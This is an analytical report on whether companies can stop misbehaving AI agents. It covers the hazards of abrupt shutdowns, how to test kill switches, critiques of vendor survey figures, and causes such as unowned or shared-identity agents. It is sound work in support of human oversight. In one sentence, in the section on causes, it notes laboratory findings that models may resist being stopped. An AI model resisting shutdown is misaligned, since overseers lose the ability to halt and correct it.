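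Sellers of agent controls tend to favour stopping a single agent. JetStream Security, for example, sells software that can isolate and restart one agent. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, the company's Jared Phipps compares stopping a whole system to closing a factory because one machine has failed. He says a misbehaving agent is usually stuck in a loop and wasting money on model use, in which case restarting only that agent is sensible. If other agents have already used its output, staff need to check them too.

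### The harm a stop can do

Stopping an agent abruptly can itself cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deletes each original after copying it. If someone terminates it after 6,000 records, neither database has all the records, and thousands of customers will be unable to log in whichever one the website uses.

Stopping an agent during a payment can cause it to pay twice. For example, an agent might send a $60 refund and be stopped before it marks the order as refunded. After a restart, it finds that the order still appears to need a refund and pays it again. Khan found a related fault in both versions of LangGraph, where resuming after a pause could repeat an action the agent had already completed.

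Engineers can prepare for an agent being interrupted partway through a task. A database can automatically undo an incomplete group of changes, although this does not work across separate companies' systems. For refunds, the agent can attach a unique number to each request so that the payment system does not pay it twice if the request is repeated. During a migration, the agent can keep the original records until staff have checked the copies.

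The security company Check Point argues that a kill switch should be a last resort, according to the Finnish electronics news site ETN. Check Point says companies should automatically stop an agent that an attacker has hijacked, but that agents more often cause problems by going too far to complete a task. In those cases, it prefers to block the dangerous action and offer the agent a safe alternative, so that a migration or a customer request is not left unfinished. In Check Point's research experiments, which did not test a commercial product, this approach prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without security controls.

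There is a good case for trying milder measures such as steering first, but steering works only if the software detects the dangerous action. The company still needs a way to stop the agent when it doesn't. Whether to wait for a safe stopping point depends on the harm the agent could do in the meantime. Letting a migration finish copying its current record may take two seconds and save hours of repairs. But if a thief is using the agent's token to export customer data, the company should revoke the token at once and deal with any unfinished work afterwards.

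### Manual and automatic triggers

People can consider circumstances that a rule does not cover, such as a promotion that makes large refunds legitimate, but they need time to read an alert, find someone with authority and log in to several systems. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing* (2026) argues that this human response is too slow, citing a CrowdStrike finding that intruders using AI moved between systems in as little as 27 seconds. That was the fastest case and concerned attackers, so a company whose agent is paying wrong refunds will often have more time.

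In the home-control test, the first wrong lamp command that a stop could have prevented typically came 7.6 seconds after the alert. In Zhan and colleagues' main tests, 99% of stop commands reached the busiest part of the system within about 2.3 seconds. An automatic trigger could therefore have acted in time, but a person would almost certainly have been too late.

Automatic rules work best for things that software can measure, such as a refund larger than the delivery fee or more than 20 refunds in an hour. They can also stop agents that have done nothing wrong. Suppose a company's agents perform 10,000 tasks a day, of which 5 are harmful. A rule that catches 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will trigger about 104 stops a day, and about 100 of them will be false alarms.

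If each false alarm terminated a task that took half an hour to repair, the company would lose 50 working hours a day. If the rule only paused the task and a person needed two minutes to check it, the checks would take a little over three hours a day. Pausing automatically and letting a person decide what to do next is therefore a sensible default. Check Point warns that people start to work around controls that interrupt them too readily.

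Automatic termination makes more sense when the evidence is clear and waiting is dangerous, such as when someone uses an agent's token from an unknown server. The termination rule also needs protection, because an attacker who can trigger it can shut down the company's agents without breaking into them.

### What an end-to-end test must show

Kiteworks calls an untested kill switch "an assumption". A test on an idle agent adds little, because such an agent has no unfinished work, waiting requests or busy sub-agents. A useful test starts with a simulated incident on a realistic copy of the system, with sub-agents running, refunds in the queue, valid refresh tokens and a job scheduled for later. The results should show:

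- how long it took to notice the problem, decide to act and make the stop effective
- that every service rejects the agent's old credentials and those of its sub-agents
- that the payment system, mail server and other affected systems record no further actions by the agent
- that no queued or scheduled work runs and no copy restarts
- that unrelated agents and services continue to work
- that staff can repair unfinished transactions and resume without repeating any action

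Evidence that an agent has stopped should come from the systems it acts on, since its control page may show a stop too early. Liu and colleagues consider a revocation complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and separate checks show that no forbidden action took place during a set period. That period should outlast the longest-lived token and include the next scheduled job, so the test for the refund agent would have to run past midnight.

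The test should also allow for an uncertain result. Zhu and Wang give the verdict "indeterminate" when a system cannot confirm that it has blocked the agent's remaining work. In their method, a system that fails to reply in time does not count as stopped.

Whether a stop works can also depend on when it arrives. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which covers the software that runs an agent's model and tools, recommends testing stops before a model request and while the model is writing, an approval is pending, a tool is running or the agent is waiting to retry. After each stop, testers should check that no new tool or model request has started and that no child process is still running.

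It also recommends repeating some of these tests 30 times, because a fault may appear only when two events happen within milliseconds of each other. One stop test of its own software failed once in ten runs, and nobody found the cause. If a stop fails 10% of the time, running the test 30 times instead of once raises the chance of revealing the fault from 10% to about 96%.

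## How many organisations can stop an agent, and how fast

Researchers have rarely asked companies whether they have stopped a working agent in a realistic test. They have asked instead whether a kill switch exists, whether software blocks an agent automatically, or how long a response takes. Vendors and journalists then report that most companies "cannot stop" their agents, which can mean any of these:

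- No automatic stop: software will not end the agent by itself, so a person has to notice the problem and act.
- No quick stop: staff can end the agent, but they need hours to do it.
- No stop at all: nobody in the company can end the agent's activity, however much time they have.

There is good evidence that most companies have no automatic way to stop an agent and fair evidence that many have no quick way, but almost no evidence that most could not stop one at all. A company without an automatic stop may still shut down a faulty refund agent five minutes after someone spots the error, while one with no way to stop it would pay wrong refunds until the money ran out.

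### The Kiteworks survey of late 2025

The 2025 figure for missing kill switches comes from Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025), which is based on a survey of 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders in the fourth quarter of 2025. Of these, 97% worked at organisations with 1,000 or more employees. Respondents reported which AI controls their organisations had in place, including purpose binding, which uses technical controls to limit an agent to the tasks and data its purpose requires.

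| Control | In place | Missing | Planning to add it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose binding | 37% | 63% | 39% |
| Kill switch | 40% | 60% | 34% |
| Network isolation | 45% | 55% | 34% |
| Input validation | 46% | 54% | 36% |
| Data minimisation | 56% | 44% | 33% |
| Continuous monitoring | 58% | 42% | 24% |
| Human review | 59% | 41% | 23% |

Kiteworks concludes that companies have invested in watching their agents and not in stopping them. The figures for monitoring and kill switches support this, since 58% of organisations had monitoring and only 40% had a kill switch. At least 18% could therefore watch an agent misbehave without a prepared way to stop it. But Kiteworks also counts human review and data minimisation as watching, although both can prevent harm. A reviewer who has to approve an action can refuse it, and an agent that never receives payment records cannot leak them.

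The 60% without a kill switch is also a share of all respondents, including those with few agents or none. Every organisation had agentic AI on its roadmap, but only 33% had or planned agents that carry out workflows on their own, and 24% had or planned ones that make decisions. Among organisations just starting with AI, 79% lacked a kill switch, compared with 46% of technology companies. A company with no agents yet does not need a way to stop them, so the 60% probably overstates how many companies run agents without a kill switch.

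In its discussion of containment, Kiteworks writes that 60% of organisations "can't quickly terminate" a misbehaving agent, but its opening overview and conclusions omit "quickly". Without that word, the claim does not follow from the lack of a kill switch, because staff can often stop an agent by deleting a key or shutting down a server by hand.

Kiteworks discloses that it used AI to analyse the data and help write the content, and warns that AI can make errors. At least one passage contradicts the table. According to that passage, 24% to 26% of organisations would still lack basic containment if companies completed 80% of their plans. For kill switches, the share would fall to 26% only if companies completed all their plans (60 − 34). At 80%, about 33% would still lack one (60 − 0.8 × 34). It is unclear whether a person or a model made this mistake, but the mistake is a reason to check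 the document's other calculations.

### How much the government figures can support

Kiteworks' worst results were for government organisations, which it calls "a generation behind". Of these, 90% lacked purpose binding, 76% lacked a kill switch, 81% lacked network isolation and 33% had no dedicated AI controls. Kiteworks does not say how many government organisations responded, but the percentages suggest about 21.

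The government group probably had 21 respondents, which would make these four results 19, 16, 17 and 7 people. This is an inference from the rounded percentages, as Kiteworks has not published the group size. No smaller group produces all four percentages, and the next size that does is 42. The other government figures, such as 52%, 62%, 71% and 95%, also fit 21. They would fit 42 too, but only if every count were even, which is unlikely.

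With only 21 government respondents, one different answer changes a result by almost 5 percentage points. Even if Kiteworks had drawn them at random, the true share of government organisations without a kill switch could be anywhere from about 55% to 89%. Roughly 58% of the other respondents lacked one, and chance could easily produce the difference between the two groups when one is so small. The evidence on purpose binding is stronger, because 90% of government respondents lacked it, compared with about 60% of the rest. It is reasonable to conclude that the government respondents were behind on that control, but not that nine in ten government bodies lack it.

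Many of these respondents may also have had few or no agents to stop. According to Kiteworks, 95% of government organisations had no plans for agents that connect to other systems through APIs, and 90% had none for decision-making agents. Only 21 government organisations were in the group, so one had API-connected agents in use or planned, and two had decision-making agents in use or planned. Kiteworks still writes that government organisations "are deploying AI agents they cannot constrain".

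Kiteworks calls Australia "the benchmark", partly because only 43% of organisations there lacked a kill switch. This praise also seems to rest on a small sample, because the Australian percentages fit a group of about 23 respondents, in which 43% would be 10.

### Two kill-switch figures in one 2026 survey

*2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk* (Kiteworks, 2026) surveyed 459 security, compliance and technology professionals in the second quarter of 2026, twice as many as the previous survey. It gives two figures for kill switches. In its main discussion of containment, 21% of organisations have one and the other 79% have "no automated mechanism" to terminate a misbehaving agent. The summary gives 30%, which according to a note is the share with a "formal documented capability" to end an agent on demand. Kiteworks measured this separately from automated session termination.

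The simplest explanation is that 30% of organisations had a documented procedure and 21% had an automatic one. But Kiteworks describes the 21% differently elsewhere:

- In a later post, Kiteworks calls it the share with a "formal" kill switch, which is how the main document describes the 30%.
- The same post states that the other 79% lack a "tested" kill switch.
- Kiteworks' *AI Agent Governance Gap Confirmed by Three 2026 Surveys* (2026) describes the 21% as able to terminate an agent's access automatically, and also as having a single control point for all systems. The main document lists that control point as a separate capability.

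A company with a written shutdown procedure may never have tested it, and a company that tests its procedure regularly may still rely on staff to carry it out by hand. Software that stops an agent automatically may cover only one of the systems the agent uses.

Kiteworks found that 23% of organisations with AI in production had never tested their ability to terminate an agent. The other 77% had not necessarily tested it. About 294 respondents had AI in production, so 77% would be about 226 organisations, but only 96 (21%) or 138 (30%) of all respondents reported having a kill switch. Many of the 226 must therefore have tested some other method or given an answer such as "don't know".

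The 21% is a share of all 459 organisations, but only 64% of them had AI in production. If every kill switch belonged to an organisation with AI in production, about 33% of those organisations had one. With the 30% figure, the share would be about 47%.

Kiteworks presents the results as more objective than they are. Its press release, *AI Readiness Score of 16 Out of 100* (2026), claims that the scores calculated from these answers cannot be "inflated by perception" because they count controls companies have deployed. But the main document states that all findings are self-reported. Asking whether a specific control exists is better than asking how confident someone feels, but respondents still have to decide what qualifies. Kiteworks writes that many described a named owner, an escalation path or a runbook (written instructions for an emergency) that nobody had executed on a live system.

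Some of the answers also contradict each other. In the main document, 33% of organisations said they forwarded logs of AI data access to a central security system, but only 29% said they produced such logs at all. Kiteworks attributes this inconsistency to the wording of the questions.

### Whether the gap grew from 60% to 79%

Kiteworks compares its two surveys and concludes that the kill-switch gap "widened, not narrowed", from 60% to 79%. But a year-on-year table in the same document shows the gap growing only to 70%, because it uses the 30% figure.

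If the larger increase were accurate, the share of organisations with a kill switch would have fallen from 40% to 21% in about six months. New AI users could not explain this drop, because both figures are shares of all respondents. In a fixed group of companies, about half of those with a kill switch would have had to give it up while AI use was growing, which is hard to believe.

The share of organisations with other controls also fell by about half, from 59% to 30% for human review and from 67% to 33% for reliable audit trails. The 2026 survey may have reached less well-prepared organisations or set stricter conditions, which is more plausible than companies abandoning so many controls at once. For example, its figure for human review covers high-risk actions, and its figure for audit trails counts only organisations whose records would reveal tampering.

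The word "automated" could account for part of the change in how many organisations report having a kill switch. In 2025 Kiteworks also reported that 84% of organisations lacked an "automated kill switch" for business partners' access. That figure covers partners rather than agents, but it suggests that fewer respondents report having a kill switch when it has to be automatic.

Kiteworks has also changed its account of what it predicted. In its 2025 document, Kiteworks reported that 60% of organisations lacked a kill switch and projected that 26% to 36% still would at the end of 2026. The lower figure assumes that companies complete all their plans, and the higher figure that they complete 70%. Kiteworks added that companies usually complete 60% to 70% of such plans, which would leave 36% to 40% without a kill switch. In its later post, Kiteworks instead writes that it had forecast 60% and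 then measured 79%.

The 2026 result missed the actual projection by much more than the post reports. This does not show that companies became less able to stop agents, because the two surveys had different respondents and probably different questions. Most respondents in both surveys reported having no kill switch, but how that share changed is unknown.

### How many can stop an agent automatically

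In Salt's 2026 survey, 17.5% of respondents could automatically stop an agent that began behaving unexpectedly in production, according to ITPro. This is close to the 21% in Kiteworks' survey, although the two surveys had different sponsors and respondents.

The Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security found that 11% of organisations automatically blocked actions outside an agent's scope. This does not mean that the other 89% are unable to stop an agent, because a company could have an effective kill switch without automatic blocking. Blocking an action also does not stop the agent itself. A payment system that rejects any refund above the delivery fee would block the refund agent's overpayments, but the agent would keep running and could go on emailing customers.

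Automatic blocking may be rarer partly because the software needs a definition of the agent's scope to block actions outside it, and many companies have never written one down. Software can shut down an agent based only on a warning sign, such as an unusual number of refunds.

A company may deliberately choose not to have an automatic stop, because false alarms can make automatic termination expensive or because it prefers to have a person decide. It then depends on how quickly its staff can notice a problem and respond.

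### How long a response takes

Three surveys asked about time, but they did not measure the same period.

| Survey | What respondents estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity, autumn 2025 | Time to detect and respond | 58% took five hours or more |
| ISACA, published March 2026 | Time to halt an AI system in a security incident | 32% within an hour, 7% longer, 56% did not know |
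| EMA for Cequence, published August 2026 | Time to detect and contain | 32.2% within minutes, 54.5% within hours |

The surveys for Zenity and Cequence gave fairly similar results. In each, more than half of respondents estimated that they needed hours, including the time to notice the problem. Because the questions differed, the results cannot show whether companies became faster between 2025 and 2026.

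ISACA, a professional association that certifies IT auditors and security staff, is a useful comparison because it does not sell software for controlling agents. Its poll, reported in *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), surveyed more than 3,400 people, far more than the vendors did, but it asked about AI systems in general. Stopping a chatbot can be as simple as taking a web page offline, whereas an agent may have credentials and queued work in several other systems.

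Not all of the 56% who did not know work for companies that would be slow, since the respondents included auditors and privacy specialists, some of whom would never have to halt an AI system themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Cybersecurity Staff Don’t Know How Fast They Could Stop a Cyber-Attack* reports that 7% expected to need more than an hour, so about four in five of the 39% who gave an estimate thought an hour would be enough. In ISACA's (2026) figures for Europe, a slightly higher share, 59%, did not know, and 21% thought they could halt a system within half an hour.

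ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that 32% of respondents said they could halt an AI system within an hour, but only 12% had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems that their organisation also tested regularly. At least 20% of all respondents therefore made that claim without having such a process. They may be right, but they would have little evidence until an incident occurred.

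ISACA's results look better than the other two partly because its question leaves out the time before anyone notices a problem, which can be most of the delay. A security manager might estimate 30 minutes to halt an agent but a full day to detect and contain an incident, because nobody would notice the problem until the next morning. Better detection could save that company most of the day, far more than the few minutes a faster kill switch would save. None of the three surveys separates the time spent noticing from the time spent stopping, so it is unclear how many companies are in this position.

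Even the fastest group in EMA's survey would have been too slow to save the database at PocketOS, and repairs can take much longer than stopping the agent. ITPro reports that more than six in ten of Salt's respondents believed they would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what a particular agent had done the day before. Until then, staff cannot be sure which refunds to correct or which customers to contact.

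### Whether companies have no way to stop an agent at all

These surveys don't measure how many companies would be unable to stop an agent even with unlimited time. The wording of Kiteworks' 60% figure comes closest, but it counts companies without a kill switch, and those companies can usually still take other steps to stop an agent.

Several results suggest that most companies have at least a crude way to stop an agent. Most of Salt's respondents who lacked an automatic stop could intervene manually or take the application offline. In the 2026 Kiteworks survey, 22% of organisations with AI deployed had revised, rolled back or restricted at least one deployment in the previous 12 months because of concerns about data security. Some of those changes may have been planned over weeks, so they are not evidence that the organisations could stop an agent quickly.

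Some companies that believe they can stop an agent may be wrong. Taking an application offline can leave access tokens valid and requests queued. If staff have not tested the shutdown, they might discover this only when, for example, the agent keeps issuing refunds.

Even when the crude method works, it can be expensive. If the refund agent runs inside the company's web shop, taking the shop offline may stop the wrong refunds within minutes, but it also stops customers from placing orders. A manager with no other way to stop the agent may reasonably hesitate while it keeps paying refunds.

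## Why the means to stop an agent is so often missing

A company may have a shutdown procedure and still be unable to use it on the agent causing trouble. Surveys and vendors point to seven causes: staff do not know the agent exists, nobody owns it, it shares an account with people or other software, it runs on a supplier's platform, the business depends on it, the company chose monitoring over containment, or the agent kept its access after its job ended. Laboratory experiments have also found that models may resist being stopped, but none of the Cloud Security Alliance, Kiteworks or ISACA surveys reports this as a cause.

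Most of the evidence consists of separate percentages. One survey found that 82% of organisations had discovered unknown agents, and another found that 60% had no kill switch. These figures do not show that the two problems occur in the same companies, let alone that one causes the other. It would help to compare how often companies with and without unknown agents lack kill switches. Without such comparisons, the case for each cause depends mainly on whether it would prevent someone from stopping an agent.

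### Agents that nobody knew about

A support worker can create an agent by switching on a feature in the helpdesk software or connecting a chatbot to the customer database. She does not have to buy anything or ask the IT department, so the agent may never appear on the list of agents that the company knows how to stop. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) explains that such an agent may also inherit permissions from an existing service account without review, and that the security team cannot decide which of its actions need human approval.

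In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, 82% of organisations had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. They found these agents most often in internal automation and scripting tools (51%), on language-model platforms (47%), and in business software with built-in automation and workflows made by developers (40% each). Yet 68% of organisations reported high confidence in their visibility into their agents. Since 82% and 68% add up to 150%, at least half of all respondents must have reported high confidence and also discovered an unknown agent.

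The Cloud Security Alliance sees this as misplaced confidence. Some of it probably is, but a company can also find unknown agents because it is looking properly. A company that discovered one in March 2025 and then searched all its systems could reasonably feel confident by January 2026. The announcement's headline that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents goes too far, because the companies now know about the agents they found. But some of the 18% that found none may not have looked.

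The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) also surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025 for Strata Identity, which sells identity management software. Only 21% of their organisations kept a real-time register of agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Zenity, 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. Those agents are not necessarily unknown to the organisations, since respondents could estimate how many there were.

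A company cannot deliberately stop an agent it does not know about, although it might stop one by accident, for example by shutting down the server it runs on. But unknown agents do not explain why so many companies have no kill switch for the agents they do know about.

### Agents without an owner

An engineer who notices an agent issuing strange refunds may have the technical access to stop it but not the authority. An owner can decide whether to stop the agent, and knows what it is for, which other work depends on it and whether its behaviour is normal. If the agent has no owner, the engineer has to find someone willing to take responsibility for the consequences.

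In the survey for Zenity, only 15% of respondents said that 76–100% of their organisation's agents had a defined owner. Another 34% put the share at 26–50%. A company in that group with 40 agents would have at least 20 without a defined owner.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) covers another Cloud Security Alliance survey, of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. A much lower share of respondents, 9%, said that no one was clearly responsible for how agents log in and what they can access. The security team was responsible at 28% of organisations, developers at 21% and the IT department at 19%. Aembit, which sells access controls for agents and other software, paid for the survey.

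The two surveys are compatible because they covered different kinds of ownership. A security team can set the access rules for all agents without knowing who runs a particular one. Responsibility is also less clear after something goes wrong. In Baron's survey, 15% of respondents did not know who was responsible for an agent's unintended action.

Some people who do not sell agent controls also support a causal link. More than half of the respondents to ISACA's poll did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system, and Infosecurity Magazine attributes this partly to confusion over who is responsible. In a post quoted by ISACA, Tamim Ahmed says that handling a real incident requires clear ownership and decision authority, among other things. These are informed interpretations of the poll, which did not measure the effect, but they are consistent with how agents are stopped.

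An administrator can disable an agent that has no owner, so missing ownership is a better sign that an agent will be slow to stop than that it can't be stopped. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio proposes in Help Net Security that the business leader who approved an agent should own its results, while the chief information security officer should be responsible for how quickly it can be stopped. This would help only if the security officer could stop the agent without first asking the business leader. Otherwise, stopping it might have to wait for both of them.

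### Agents that share an identity

Revoking an agent's access affects everyone and everything that uses the same identity. Baron's survey asked how organisations represent an agent when it acts, and respondents could give more than one answer. The last column below follows from how each type of account works.

| Identity the agent uses | Share of organisations | What else may stop if staff disable it |
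|---|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% | Other functions of the same application |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% | Every other program that uses the account |
| A dedicated identity for the agent | 36% | Only work that depends on the agent |
| A human user's identity | 31% | That employee's own access |

Another 12% did not know. Companies often use several of these arrangements at once, so a security team may be able to stop one agent cleanly but not another.

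Shared identities also make it harder to work out which agent to stop. If a log records only the account's name, nobody can tell from it whether an employee or an agent issued a refund. In Baron's survey, 32% of respondents said they could "very clearly" distinguish the actions of agents from those of people. The headline of the announcement, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), refers to the other 68% but omits the word "very", and that group may include many organisations that can usually tell the difference. In the same survey, 69% agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever started them.

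In the survey for Strata Identity, which set a higher standard, only 28% of respondents could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system across all environments. Judging by both surveys, most companies can trace some of what their agents do, but only a minority can do so everywhere. Tracing can be slow even for a company that builds agents. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July 2026 that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face of 11–13 July.

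Companies share identities partly because it is convenient. Half of Baron's respondents estimated that setting up and maintaining a typical agent's login took at least a day of engineering work, and 7% put it at more than ten days. Reusing an existing account takes minutes. Programs also share an identity if developers copy one static API key into several of them. In the survey for Strata Identity, 44% of organisations used static API keys for agents or planned to.

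Shared accounts have the firmest technical basis of the seven causes. A company can still stop an agent that uses a shared account, but only with what the Cloud Security Alliance calls "a blunt instrument". The surveys show that sharing is common, but not how often it has delayed stopping an agent.

### How a kill switch on paper can fail

Suppose the company with the refund agent now has a written kill-switch procedure, in which staff find the agent in a register, call its owner and disable its account. They tested the procedure last month on the refund agent, which has its own account, and it worked.

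Before leaving the company, a support manager built a second agent in the helpdesk software to give customers a $20 credit when their parcels are late. She never registered it, and it shares a helpdesk account with the website's customer chat and the system that sends delivery notices. At 09:00 one Monday, after someone renames the labels on support tickets, the agent starts giving the credit to everyone with an open ticket, one customer a minute.

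1. At 10:00 an accountant reports the credits. The security team finds only one agent in the register that pays customers, the refund agent, and disables its account. The kill switch works perfectly, but the credits continue because the team has stopped the wrong agent.
2. At 10:45 engineers trace the credits to the helpdesk account. The payment log does not record which program sent each request, so they cannot tell whether the cause is an agent, the chat service or an employee.
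3. At 11:30 the security team proposes disabling the account, which would also shut down the chat and the delivery notices. The support department says that IT manages the account. IT says that support must have set up whatever is using it. Neither will approve the shutdown.
4. At 14:00 the operations director approves it. The credits stop at once, and so do the chat and the delivery notices.

By then, the agent has issued 300 credits, worth $6,000. If it had been in the register with an owner and its own account, the team could have stopped it by 10:05, after 65 credits worth $1,300, and customers could have kept using the chat.

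The longest delay, two and a half hours, came from the missing owner and the shared account together. An owner would have known where to find the agent in the helpdesk software and could have switched it off there without touching the account. If the agent had had its own account, the team could have disabled that account without worrying about the chat, even without knowing who had built the agent.

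If a survey had reached the company that morning, its security manager could truthfully have reported a documented and tested kill switch.

### Agents on a supplier's platform

When an agent runs on a supplier's servers, the customer cannot end the agent's processes directly. The customer has to rely on the supplier's controls, which may be too crude for the situation.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. Most of the researchers work at universities, and the index is not marketing for a security product. They found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the agents, but none for four others that can work autonomously. Three of these four, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, are platforms that companies use to automate business tasks. On some business platforms, the only choice was to stop every agent or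 withdraw the deployment.

Staufer and colleagues may have missed undocumented stop buttons, because they relied on public information and did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A company that runs n8n on its own server can also stop its agents by switching off the server, even without a documented stop button.

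A customer usually keeps some control of its own over a supplier's agent. If the agent uses the customer's payment system, the customer can revoke that access. The customer has less control when the agent works on data that the same supplier stores. An agent built into a company's sales software, for example, may read and change customer records without using any credential that the company issued. The company then has to use the supplier's controls or ask for help.

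Few companies have prepared to ask a supplier to stop an agent. In Kiteworks' 2025 survey, 87% of organisations had no joint incident plan with their partners, and 89% had never practised responding to an incident with them. The questions covered partners and suppliers in general, so they do not measure readiness to stop a supplier's agent. Still, a company that has never rehearsed with a supplier may spend the first hour of an incident finding out whom to call.

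Staufer and colleagues describe an agent on HubSpot's platform as a joint product of HubSpot and its customer, in which neither fully controls or sees the other's part. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of the agent, and the customer cannot inspect the model. This division is one reason the means to stop an agent can be coarse or incomplete, but their index does not show how often customers have tried to stop an agent and failed.

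### Agents the business depends on

A manager who stops an agent causes a definite and visible loss to avoid one that may not happen. Suppose stopping a refund agent means taking the web shop offline, which costs $5,000 an hour in lost orders. An alert has a 20% chance of being genuine, and a genuine fault would cost $10,000 an hour. Waiting an hour to investigate then costs $2,000 on average, less than the $5,000 lost by stopping, so it is reasonable to wait. If a genuine fault would cost $50,000 an hour, waiting costs $10,000 on average, and the manager should stop the agent before investigating.

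Managers rarely have such figures during an incident. They may also expect more blame for closing the shop over a false alarm than for waiting an hour to act on a real one, which could make them hesitate too long.

The surveys provide little evidence that depending on agents makes companies slow to stop them. In Baron's survey, 73% of respondents expected agents to become very important or critical to their organisation within a year, but that is a forecast, and a company can stop an agent promptly even if it depends on it. Nandakumara's remark that nobody wants to disturb a useful workflow is about narrowing an agent's permissions, which is less urgent than an emergency stop.

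Other sources describe why staff might be cautious. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* warns that removing an agent carelessly can cause security problems and service outages. Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI*, written after US lawmakers proposed government powers to shut down AI models, advises companies to make sure their business processes would survive a supplier going offline. Neither source measures how dependence on an agent or supplier affects decisions during an incident.

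Better evidence suggests that depending on an agent does not usually prevent a company from stopping it. CX Dive reports a survey of more than 2,500 senior decision-makers at large companies by Sinch, which sells customer-messaging services. About three-quarters of the companies had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch, including 81% of those with mature governance. Customers used these agents directly, so stopping them would have been noticeable. Some companies may have planned the withdrawal over weeks of discussion, so the survey does not rule out hesitation, but it does show that most were willing to act eventually.

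### Monitoring instead of containment

More companies in Kiteworks's 2025 survey had monitoring than kill switches. Kiteworks says this is because logging satisfies auditors and doesn't require changes to a company's architecture, while building containment reveals weaknesses that organisations "would rather not discover". Kiteworks presents no survey question that tested this explanation.

The technical part of the explanation is sound. Software that logs the refund agent's requests can run separately from the refund process, so refunds still go through if it fails. Software that blocks requests has to sit between the agent and the payment system and judge each request correctly. A mistake can stop legitimate refunds, so engineers have to test the rules before they switch the software on.

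Auditors' preferences are less clearly responsible. Respondents to the survey for Zenity named HIPAA, the US law on health data (43%), a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (37%), and the security standards SOC 2 or ISO 27001 (34%) as the main influences on how they govern agents. But the survey does not show that these rules lead companies to choose monitoring over containment.

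Staufer and colleagues provide some independent support. They found documented compliance standards for 25 of the 30 agents in their index, but documented sandboxing or similar isolation for only nine. However, the index covers the companies that make agents, not their customers. It also does not show that suppliers invested in monitoring instead, since 12 of the agents offered no usage monitoring or only warned users who had reached a limit.

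Several other results count against the explanation:

- Continuous monitoring may be rare too. Simko (2026), in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, a post for Token Security, reports that only 16% of organisations in its survey monitored agents continuously. In Kiteworks' survey the figure was 58%, so the two probably set different standards.
- The consultancy Deloitte found that about 80% of organisations lacked mature governance for agents, which it defines to include real-time monitoring and audit trails as well as clear boundaries.
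- In the survey for Strata Identity, 84% of organisations doubted that they could pass an audit focused on agents' behaviour or access. If their monitoring were enough to satisfy auditors, they should have been more confident.
- For high-impact actions, 59% of Baron's respondents used policy restrictions and 53% required human approval or review. Only 39% chose the answer that described logging and monitoring after the fact.

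Kiteworks' own data also suggest that monitoring and containment tend to go together. Organisations with reliable audit trails were 20 percentage points more likely to have purpose binding than those without. If companies were buying logs as a substitute for containment, those with audit trails should have been less likely to have purpose binding. Well-run security teams probably do more of both and start with whatever is easier.

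Haste may explain the lack of kill switches better than the claim about auditors, which is mostly Kiteworks' opinion. In Illumio's survey, 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. A company in a hurry will probably add a log first because it takes less work, and may not get round to adding a kill switch.

### Agents that nobody retired

When a project ends, the team may stop using its agent without removing it. The agent's scheduled jobs can keep running, and its credentials can stay valid. The Cloud Security Alliance calls this buildup "retirement debt". Simko gives the example of an agent that poses little risk in January but by December has access to a live database, after its creator has forgotten it or left the company.

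Companies surveyed for Token Security paid more attention to creating agents than to removing them. Simko reports that 52% had a defined process for creating or introducing an agent. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 59% clearly documented what each agent was for and 68% reviewed permissions, but only 21% had a formal decommissioning process. Only 19% were highly confident that they fully retired their agents. A small company can remove agents properly without a formal process, but the low confidence suggests that informal methods do not work very well either.

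Permission reviews should catch some of the agents and accounts left behind. A reviewer who finds that an agent has not run for three months can delete its account. But a review covers only the agents and accounts on the reviewer's list, and if the old agent used a shared service account, that account will still show activity from its other users.

Changing credentials regularly would also cut off forgotten agents, because nobody would give them the new ones. In Baron's survey, 33% of respondents did not know how often their organisation changed its agents' credentials, and 9% said it rarely or never did.

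Poor decommissioning adds to the number of agents that nobody remembers or owns, which makes an existing kill switch less useful, but it does not directly explain why a company has no kill switch. Poor decommissioning and the lack of a kill switch may also share a cause, because retiring an agent and stopping it in an emergency both require a list of its processes, credentials and scheduled jobs. A company that cannot compile this list for a planned retirement is unlikely to manage it during an incident, when it has much less time.

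### Whether ordinary tools are enough

A sceptic could argue that companies can already stop most agents and lack only a product sold as a "kill switch". An administrator can disable an account, revoke a token or shut down a server, as administrators did long before agents existed. Nandakumara takes a similar view of access, saying that without the AI it is "the familiar problem of a new identity with broad credentials and no role".

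Baron's survey is the best support for this argument. To limit an agent's access, 49% of organisations disabled its identity, 49% revoked its active session tokens and 42% shut down the computing environment it ran in. Only 7% had no clear way to revoke access, although 21% said they relied only on manual review and intervention. Some 64% were at least moderately confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access.

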